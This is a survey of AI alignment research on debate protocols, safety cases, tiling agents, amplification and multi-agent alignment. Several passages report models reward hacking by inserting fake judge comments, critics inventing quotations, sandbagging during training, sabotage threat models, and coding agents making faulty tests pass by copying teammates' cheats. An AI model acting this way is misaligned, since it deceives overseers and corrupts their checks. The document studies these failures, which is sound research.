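In iterated amplification, a person gathers answers to many subquestions. Debate, a related proposal, follows a single line of argument, which two competing AI systems choose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win.

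"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises the point most likely to win instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather. If both play well, a short exchange is therefore evidence of how a full discussion would have ended. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

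### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The computer may need exponentially many steps, because it can reuse its memory. Examples include finding the best move in a board game of limited length and counting the primes below a very large number.

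A program that runs for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps illustrates the proof. Alice claims that it ends by printing "yes", and she has to write down what the program's memory contains halfway through. If her claim about the ending is false, at least one half of her account must also be false. Either the program doesn't get from the start to her midpoint, or it doesn't get from her midpoint to the end she describes. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice writes down the memory in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it by applying the program's rules once.

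If Alice's original claim is true, she can report the real contents of the memory every time, so the last step will be correct whatever Bob picks. If the claim is false, Bob can pick a false half every time, and the last step will be wrong. Either way the honest side wins, and the judge follows only one path of 20 choices through an argument with about a million leaves. A program with *n* bits of memory can pass through at most 2ⁿ states before repeating one, so about *n* rounds are enough for any problem in PSPACE.

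A judge working alone could decide only the problems in P. A judge who checks evidence from a single system could decide those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. In theory, adding an opponent lets the judge decide the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be a much larger class.

The theorem assumes a lot:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which half is false.
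- They play perfectly, which means that training has already succeeded.
- The judge applies a fixed rule and never makes a mistake.
- The question has an exact definition that reduces to steps the judge can check, and chance plays no part in them.

Only the first of these is about computing power. A biased judge or a vague question would cause problems however much computing power was available. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy, and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with real people and real models.

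Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole picture then debated, one for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit, by revealing three pixels each. The judge now picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to name its digit at the start, and without that rule the six-pixel figure fell to 74.4%. The test was easy for the honest debater because its opponent could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them.

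### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives a fuller account of the physics debates that Barnes's team at OpenAI ran with people. At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made each side state explicit claims and argue about one of them at a time. Some used ambiguous wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To address this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what has happened since.

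The team found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be wrong, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

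A judge would probably see through that trick, but Barnes and Christiano believed they could build less obvious arguments of this kind for every physics problem they had studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything, without ever needing to know which assumptions are false.

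Suppose that one of the million steps in Alice's argument is wrong and Bob has to guess where. He has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of picking the right half 20 times in a row, and would need about 727,000 debates to have an even chance of finding the flaw. The judge can't just take Bob's word that a flaw exists, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Flaws are much easier to find if the conclusion fails only when at least 1% of the steps are wrong, because 300 random checks would then find a bad step about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough or robust enough for this kind of checking. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified that way.

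Irving and others had warned years earlier that the perfect play their theory assumed might take too much computing, but it took experiments to show how easily a dishonest debater could exploit that assumption in ordinary language.

### Limiting the honest side's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater wins with work that grows only slightly faster than *T*, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the argument with a million steps, Bob has to examine all of them, which is easy for a computer, and the human judge examines one.

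This avoids obfuscation because Alice has to write out the argument in steps that a person could judge, and the debaters can predict those judgements accurately. Bob can therefore find a bad step by checking each step in order.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to judgements that vary. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear flaw. She predicts that three quarters of people would call one study flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

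The proof needs a limit on how far small errors can spread. If every prediction is wrong by less than ε, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *K*ε. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. It can still be very large. The protocol as published asks for

192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100

judgements, which is about 20 million when *K* = 1. That is more than the number of steps in the example. The constants are probably much larger than they need to be, but a result that human effort "does not grow" says little about whether anyone could afford it.

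The method also fails if nobody can write down the full argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion quickly by using concepts that people lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people could judge may be far too long for the system to produce. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines whether a single system could replace the two debaters in this setting. For very long arguments, however, theorists went back to following one path through the tree.

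### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge.

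Alice earns a reward when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. In each round, the protocol compares the probability Bob gave earlier for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for the claim's parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human verdict.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and neither side knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Since 90% is a fair estimate for whichever part Alice picks, she can't exploit it, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

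The danger is that Bob could defeat a correct argument in the same way, by spreading a little doubt over all its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose something changes the answers to some subclaims, and the chance of a change is at most ε for each one. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the changes are arranged,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

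Suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies found a drug effective, and 60 did. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong, a quarter of them, so ρ = 4. By contrast, if an argument has 60 steps that must all be correct, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two ever fail together, the conclusion fails 60% of the time, so ρ = 60. Evidence from many independent sources tends to be stable, while mathematical proofs usually are not. For the mathematical parts of an argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs, which AI systems can now often write.

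If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its parts, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. If she is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average reward across many questions to roughly that amount multiplied by the share she answers correctly. This limit holds even for unstable arguments, for which the protocol may reject a true claim but still gives Alice no incentive to make a false one.

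Stability also determines how many debates training requires. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over six levels, there are a million leaves. With ρ = 4, developers need roughly 4⁶ = 4,096 debates to get a useful training signal, instead of a million. The number doesn't fall for the program that ran for 2²⁰ steps, because each claim about it depends on two halves that must both be right. That gives ρ = 2, so 20 levels require roughly 2²⁰ debates, or about a million.

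Two features of the proof limit its practical use. First, the bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, and for the 90 drug studies it is too large for any computer to handle. Second, the proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers in advance, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one.

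The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of one subclaim given others, but the proof needed the overall probability of each subclaim. Three of the present authors found and corrected the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to dispute. If Alice says that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug when in fact no majority does, she has misdescribed at least 15 of the 60, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie by picking one of the 60 at random. Honest play is the best strategy against any opponent and on every individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee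 for Bob held only on average and his strategy depended on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can need fundamentally fewer checks if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts without assuming anything about how people reach them. This rules out a general solution for fragile arguments within that approach, which all the earlier theory took.

Stability could become part of a guarantee whose conditions can be tested. ρ is easy to calculate for a simple rule such as a majority vote, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often informal arguments about real questions would meet those conditions.

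Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that debaters may have no way to learn a winning strategy even if one exists. In training, debaters have to infer the judge's standards from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found problems on which a learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. With *d* = 20, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to something like 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases, but they show that a proof about perfect play can leave out most of the difficulty of training.

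### Language models as debaters and judges

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read, and the judge became more accurate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested judges weaker than the debaters on subjects like mathematics, coding and logic, and found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the gain in the first experiment probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Supervising very capable AI is more like the second experiment, since the judge may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

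Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps in this harder case. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and scored the judges, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

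Debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs and made no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less after a critic had given its view. Further rounds of rebuttal didn't help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

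People may make better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with model judges, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgements improved after a debate. The effect on weaker models ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold, which favours the truth only when those positions are correct.

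None of these tests trained the debaters to win, though such training is central to the proposal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

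Ordinary training soon led to reward hacking, with the judge's scores rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and about 30% of the way through training it did so roughly 90% of the time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solutions did not deteriorate. Peak accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. This gain is small, and the stability matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

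The critic learned to win debates rather than give the judge honest advice. In early trials it wrote at great length, which impressed the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its arguments to 50–150 words, and they think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking them. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

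Another of their tests is relevant to whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it only to do that, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A model can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge. Barnes and Christiano had found a similar problem with human experts, who often had good reasons for a belief but could not explain them to a layperson.

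This is a fairly clear case of a design transferring from theory to practice, although only the opposing critic transferred. In the theorem, debate gets its power from dividing a huge argument into parts and following a single path through it. The experiment didn't test that mechanism, because the judge read a complete solution and one or two replies. It also gave obfuscated arguments little chance to appear. Mathematics has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to spot in subjects that don't.

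### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a safety case that relied on debate would need. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

In one imagined scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. For a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, the system works in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets everything. Developers have trained the system by debate and continue to train it while it works. Before anyone uses the paper, it has to survive several further debates about whether it is true.

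The argument is that the system has learned to play the debate game well, that a system that plays well is usually right, that its error rate stays low in use, and that a few errors can't do serious harm. The following table breaks this into smaller premises.

| Premise | Evidence needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good play is possible with realistic computing power | A proof | Proved for prover-estimator debate, if arguments are stable |
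| Training leads to good play | Signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the model isn't holding back | Levelling off is measurable; the guarantee is open |
| Debate gives the same answers as an exhaustive discussion | A proof | Proved on average, for stable arguments |
| Research questions have stable arguments | None identified | Open |
| Human verdicts have no large systematic bias | Trial debates | Measurable where the answers are known; open elsewhere |
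| The error rate stays low in use | Checks on the continuing training | Measurable in part |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | Analysis of possible attacks | Depends on the setting and on expert judgement |

The last premise depends on whether the system makes fewer errors than sabotage requires. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions before each reset and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It then makes about ten errors, which Buhl and colleagues assume happen where they do the most harm. Ten errors would be too few if sabotage took 50 bad actions, but if it took only five, the error rate would be far too high.

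The largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model holds back during training. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting it but say they don't know how to rule it out. They also doubt that even an exhaustive discussion would always reach the truth. For example, a debater might define a word differently in two branches of the debate, and a judge who saw only the ends of the branches would miss it. A researcher's sense of which projects are promising may also be hard to defend step by step.

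Lechner and colleagues' later result gives more reason to doubt the premise about human verdicts. Buhl and colleagues expected judges' random mistakes to cancel out over training, and worried only about systematic ones. The theorem about bad verdicts doesn't refute this, because it allows the errors to fall in the worst possible places, but it does mean that a low overall error rate is not enough on its own.

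Safety engineers might also object to the form of the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas established practice is to look for hazards throughout the system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which starts with the choice of training method and includes further training during use. But the sketch gives much more space to whether the system will be honest than to what could go wrong around it.

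Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques. It also doesn't apply to a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single action, since even a very low error rate would then be too high. They hope such systems could be made safer by generating many candidate actions and using debate to check them before the system acts.

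## Whether aligned agents can be combined or succeeded without losing alignment

A developer who trusts an AI system might ask it to design its replacement, or set many copies of it to work on one problem. The replacement or the group of copies could be misaligned even if the original system was aligned. Theorists at MIRI first studied the strictest form of succession, in which an agent builds a successor only after proving that the successor will behave well.

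### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, so one design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

Suppose an agent reasons in a mathematical theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster, so it can't work out in advance what the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each of its actions is safe. To conclude that the actions really are safe, the agent needs the principle

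if T proves φ, then φ is true

for every statement φ that the successor might prove. Anyone who relies on T seems to accept this already. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that if T can prove this principle for some φ, then T can prove φ itself.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then φ." If T can prove the principle for φ, the following reasoning can take place inside T.

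1. Suppose that T proves S. T can check that proof, so T also proves "T proves S".
2. Together, S and "T proves S" imply φ, so T proves φ.
3. By the principle, φ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if T proves S, then φ. This is exactly the content of S, so T has now proved S.
5. T can confirm that it has proved S, so φ follows.

A theory that could prove the principle for every statement would prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons in T.

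An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. For example, a sequence of theories can start with T₀ and continue to T₁₀₀, with each new theory formed by adding to the previous one the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. After 100 replacements, the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. A system that replaced itself every week would reach that point in just under two years, and each new version would be able to prove less than the previous one.

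A defender of the research argued against settling for less than proof. Someone who made a billion changes to their own mind would need extraordinary confidence in each one, and the defender knew of no way to reach it without formally checked proofs. For a 99% chance of surviving all billion changes, each could have at most about a 1 in 100 billion chance of going wrong. Testing can't establish a risk that low, since it would take about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95% sure of it. This is a good argument for proof if an AI system will change itself that often, but a much weaker one if it makes a few large changes that people can examine.

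### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless chains of agents, which *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes. In each chain, every agent can justify building the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. At least one chain suffers from the procrastination paradox. For example, suppose the agents must press a button at some point. The first agent proves that its successor will either press the button or leave the job to another trustworthy successor, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

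Another remedy, parametric polymorphism, puts an unspecified whole number κ into the theory. When a successor proves a statement about κ, the agent accepts the same statement about κ − 1. The agent never learns the value of κ, so the chain of successors never runs out. A participant in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that such an agent can always build another like itself, and can prove this. But it doesn't fully trust its successor, because it accepts a slightly weaker statement than the one the successor proved. According to the same discussion, these designs work for agents that accept any plan that is good enough or that improves on a fallback plan, but not for agents that look for the best plan.

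*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes a different solution, in which the second agent can think but not act. The first agent then needs to accept only particular conclusions, which a modified logic can handle. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of its code are off limits. The restriction might be sensible, but it removes much of the reason for building a successor.

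One reader of the 2013 draft suggested that the agent should check only that its successor will never act without a proof in T and will never build anything that lacks this rule. An agent can prove such facts about a program without trusting T. If the developers trust T, this check may be enough. But no successor could ever adopt better axioms, even if everyone agreed they were better.

The obstacle also affects agents other than MIRI's. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. These logics underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

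### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. But he didn't show that such agents would trust themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of that kind. Under the paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't alter that later self given the chance.

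Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at the start. They assume a fair world, where rewards depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. The agent can then directly choose any behaviour it could get by modifying itself, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a mind it can't predict.

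Their more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, and such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives its other self a probability *p* of pressing green, then green is worth 10*p* and red is worth 5(1 − *p*), so it presses red whenever *p* is below one third. The agent can therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, even though both selves have the same goal.

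To prove that this agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise. They also allow each self-modification to change only one decision, and require the agent to know how good its best future choice will be before it knows which choice that is, which they compare to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the results as mathematical sketches and accept that theorems of this type are far from giving practical advice. Replacing the ideal probabilities with those of a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if betting on them, creates a new problem because its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary.

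*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises a related possibility for heuristic estimators, hypothetical procedures that estimate a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator might raise its estimate given only the information that a good argument for a higher one exists. Löb's theorem doesn't appear to rule out this kind of self-trust, but nobody can test the idea properly until someone specifies how the estimator works.

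The obstacle is a theorem about a kind of agent that nobody has built. Developers approve new models after testing them, and they would do the same with a model designed by another model. Developers also need more than self-trust. An agent with bad goals that trusts its successors will pass those goals on, and an agent that sees no reason to change itself might resist people who want to change it.

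### The amplification induction

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has copies of the model to help, relies on people and training instead of proof. Its safety argument is an induction:

- The first agent is aligned, because it is a trusted person or a close imitation of one.
- If a model is aligned, a person working with several copies of it forms an aligned group.
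- If the group is aligned, so is the model that developers train to imitate it.

If all three statements are exactly true, alignment survives any number of rounds. If each round preserves it with a probability of only 99%, the chance that it survives 20 rounds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

and for 100 rounds it is 37%. To be 99% sure after 20 rounds, developers would need each round to succeed 99.95% of the time. The calculation assumes that lost alignment never comes back. Christiano hoped that well-intentioned copies would notice and correct one another's mistakes, in which case the losses need not add up. The puzzle experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran can't settle this, because an error-free program split up the questions and nothing in the puzzles gave a model a reason to behave badly.

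### Reliability amplification

Errors can also build up within a single round, because a group's answer may depend on many separate decisions. Engineers deal with unreliable hardware by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. If each run fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. With a 1% failure rate, the result is 0.03%. Twenty rounds at that rate would preserve alignment 99.4% of the time.

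In 2016 Christiano proposed a version of this for agents, called reliability amplification. Three agents discuss a problem and each proposes an action. All three then vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Christiano added the scheme to his own code, but listed several ways in which it is harder than repeating a calculation:

- A calculation has one right answer, while a question may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting doesn't help.
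- An agent often has to carry out a plan over many steps. If the group follows one agent's first step, it may depend on that agent for the rest, so the agents need to develop a plan that any of them could continue.
- One unaligned agent that is much cleverer than the others could talk them into a bad choice.
- Time spent on judging proposals is time not spent on the problem.

The gain also shrinks if the agents' failures overlap, and it disappears if they all fail on exactly the same questions. Suppose that half of the 10% failure rate comes from questions on which every copy fails, and the remaining failures are independent. The majority of three is then wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all failures were independent. On a question that a single copy gets wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the failure rate to 65%. Copies of one model have the same training and the same weaknesses,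 so the assumption of independent errors is the one most likely to fail.

### Security amplification

Christiano treated shared failures as a separate problem in *universality and security amplification*. An "attack" is a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to, such as a clever argument for sabotage. An argument that works on one agent would also work on ten copies of it, so copying the agent does not protect the group. The goal of security amplification is to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

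The idea is to split each question so finely that no member sees enough of an attack for it to work. Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

where μ(*Q*) is the probability that a particular random way of generating questions would produce *Q*. Splitting usually lowers this number. "When did this happen?" could come up while answering a great many questions about history, so it is more likely to turn up at random than any one of them. If every complex question breaks into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one member, a successful attack on the group has to be more complex than that. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

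The approach then depends on whether the simplest questions are safe. Christiano estimated that a team of testers could check about 100 million random questions, or a complexity of about 27 bits. He felt fairly safe assuming that none of these would be an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but very unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, or 100 bits. He was also sure that his definition of complexity would need replacing.

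Security of this kind reduces ability. If no member may see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may be left looking up words in a dictionary. Reliability amplification also reduces ability. Suppose a round of amplification makes the system more capable but multiplies its error rate by ten, and a round of voting halves the error rate. It takes about 3.3 rounds of voting to cancel the increase in errors, so the method makes progress only if amplification adds more than 3.3 times the ability that each round of voting takes away.

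Yudkowsky's main objection to the whole approach, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, was that it has too many settings of this sort. Christiano could answer each difficulty, but Yudkowsky thought the answers made other difficulties worse, and he couldn't see one consistent choice that met them all. This is a fair criticism of a plan that nobody has carried out in full, but it doesn't prove that no such choice exists.

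Christiano also conceded that individually cooperative agents might not be cooperative as a group, even if nobody attacks it. One member might ask what the user wants and another might ask which behaviour best serves those wants. Both steps look harmless, but together they make a maximiser that may resist correction. Ideas and habits might also compete as they pass between members, and the ones that spread best might be harmful. Christiano expected the same amplification methods to fix the competition between ideas and habits, but thought the accidental maximiser needed new theory.

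### When every member gains from joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when several agents can merge into one to the benefit of all of them. They represent each agent by a probability distribution *Pᵢ* over outcomes, and measure how much it likes an outcome *o* by log *Pᵢ*(*o*), the quantity that language-model training maximises. The merged agent's distribution is

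*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *Pₙ*(*o*)^βₙ,

where the weights β add up to 1. This is logarithmic pooling, and it is what happens when an engineer averages the raw scores that several networks assign to the next word. A member gains if its average log *Pᵢ* is higher under the merged distribution than under its own.

Lee and colleagues prove that when agents are merged, all of them can gain if there are three or more possible outcomes, but with only two, one can gain only if another loses. Suppose two agents each give 90% probability to a compromise, 9% to their own favourite and 1% to the other's favourite. With equal weights, the merged agent gives about 94% to the compromise and 3% to each favourite. This raises each member's average score from −0.358 to −0.318, whereas averaging their probabilities lowers it to −0.445. The theorem shows that averaging can never benefit one member without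 harming another, because it amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a member's subagents. Lee and colleagues expect that an agent can benefit from joining a group even though one of its subagents does not. They also prove that for some collections of agents, no choice of weights benefits every agent. They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to play a helpful character makes a hostile opposite easier to bring out. Within their model, drawing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than strengthening the helpful one does.

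This theory describes whether the members are satisfied, which is different from whether the group is aligned. In the example, merging makes the compromise more likely, whatever the compromise is. If both agents gave a 90% probability to cheating on a test, the merged agent would cheat 94% of the time and both members would be better off. The theory also describes networks whose outputs are added together, whereas most teams of AI agents exchange messages.

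### The cost of reaching agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agents that communicate. A group of *N* agents, some human and some AI, has *M* tasks, and each task has an objective whose value the agents must estimate. They begin with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates differ by at most ε. The paper assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power, reason perfectly and want to agree, so any difficulty they still face should be at least as bad in practice.

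Nayebi proves that the agents will succeed, but the upper bound on the number of messages they need grows in proportion to *D*, the number of states a task can be in. A task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, the bound grows exponentially with *D*.

These are upper limits, so a cleverer method might do better. Nayebi also gives a lower limit, according to which some sets of tasks require at least on the order of

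*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication by any method. For 1,000 tasks, ten agents and ε = 0.01, this comes to roughly 660,000 bits, less than a single photograph takes up. It becomes a serious barrier only if the number of tasks or agents is enormous, as it might be if developers tried to align a system with every human value separately.

The *N*² factor is also doubtful. Nayebi shows that each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits and then adds up all the pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the example behind the proof, each agent holds a number and all must estimate the sum. They could pass a running total down a line and send the result back, which takes about 2*N* messages. The growth with the number of tasks matters more than the growth with the number of agents, as Nayebi agrees.

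In companion work, the same researcher recommends aligning AI with a small set of goals that most people could accept. The agent's priorities, in strict order, are deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. A theorem extends these properties over many steps and to any agents the system creates, with a failure probability that grows only in proportion to errors in learning and planning. On paper, this directly answers the succession problem, but one reader objected that the hard part is getting a real AI system to follow the priorities at all.

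### How cheating spreads through a team

These theorems don't describe how language models behave when they read each other's work. Vaid tested this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

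Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic label marked each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In later experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the file and changed one detail at a time. The following figures come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

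| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The label evidently acted as permission, and some agents gave it as their reason. But the label can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. The agents could also see in the code a method that worked, when every honest attempt had failed.

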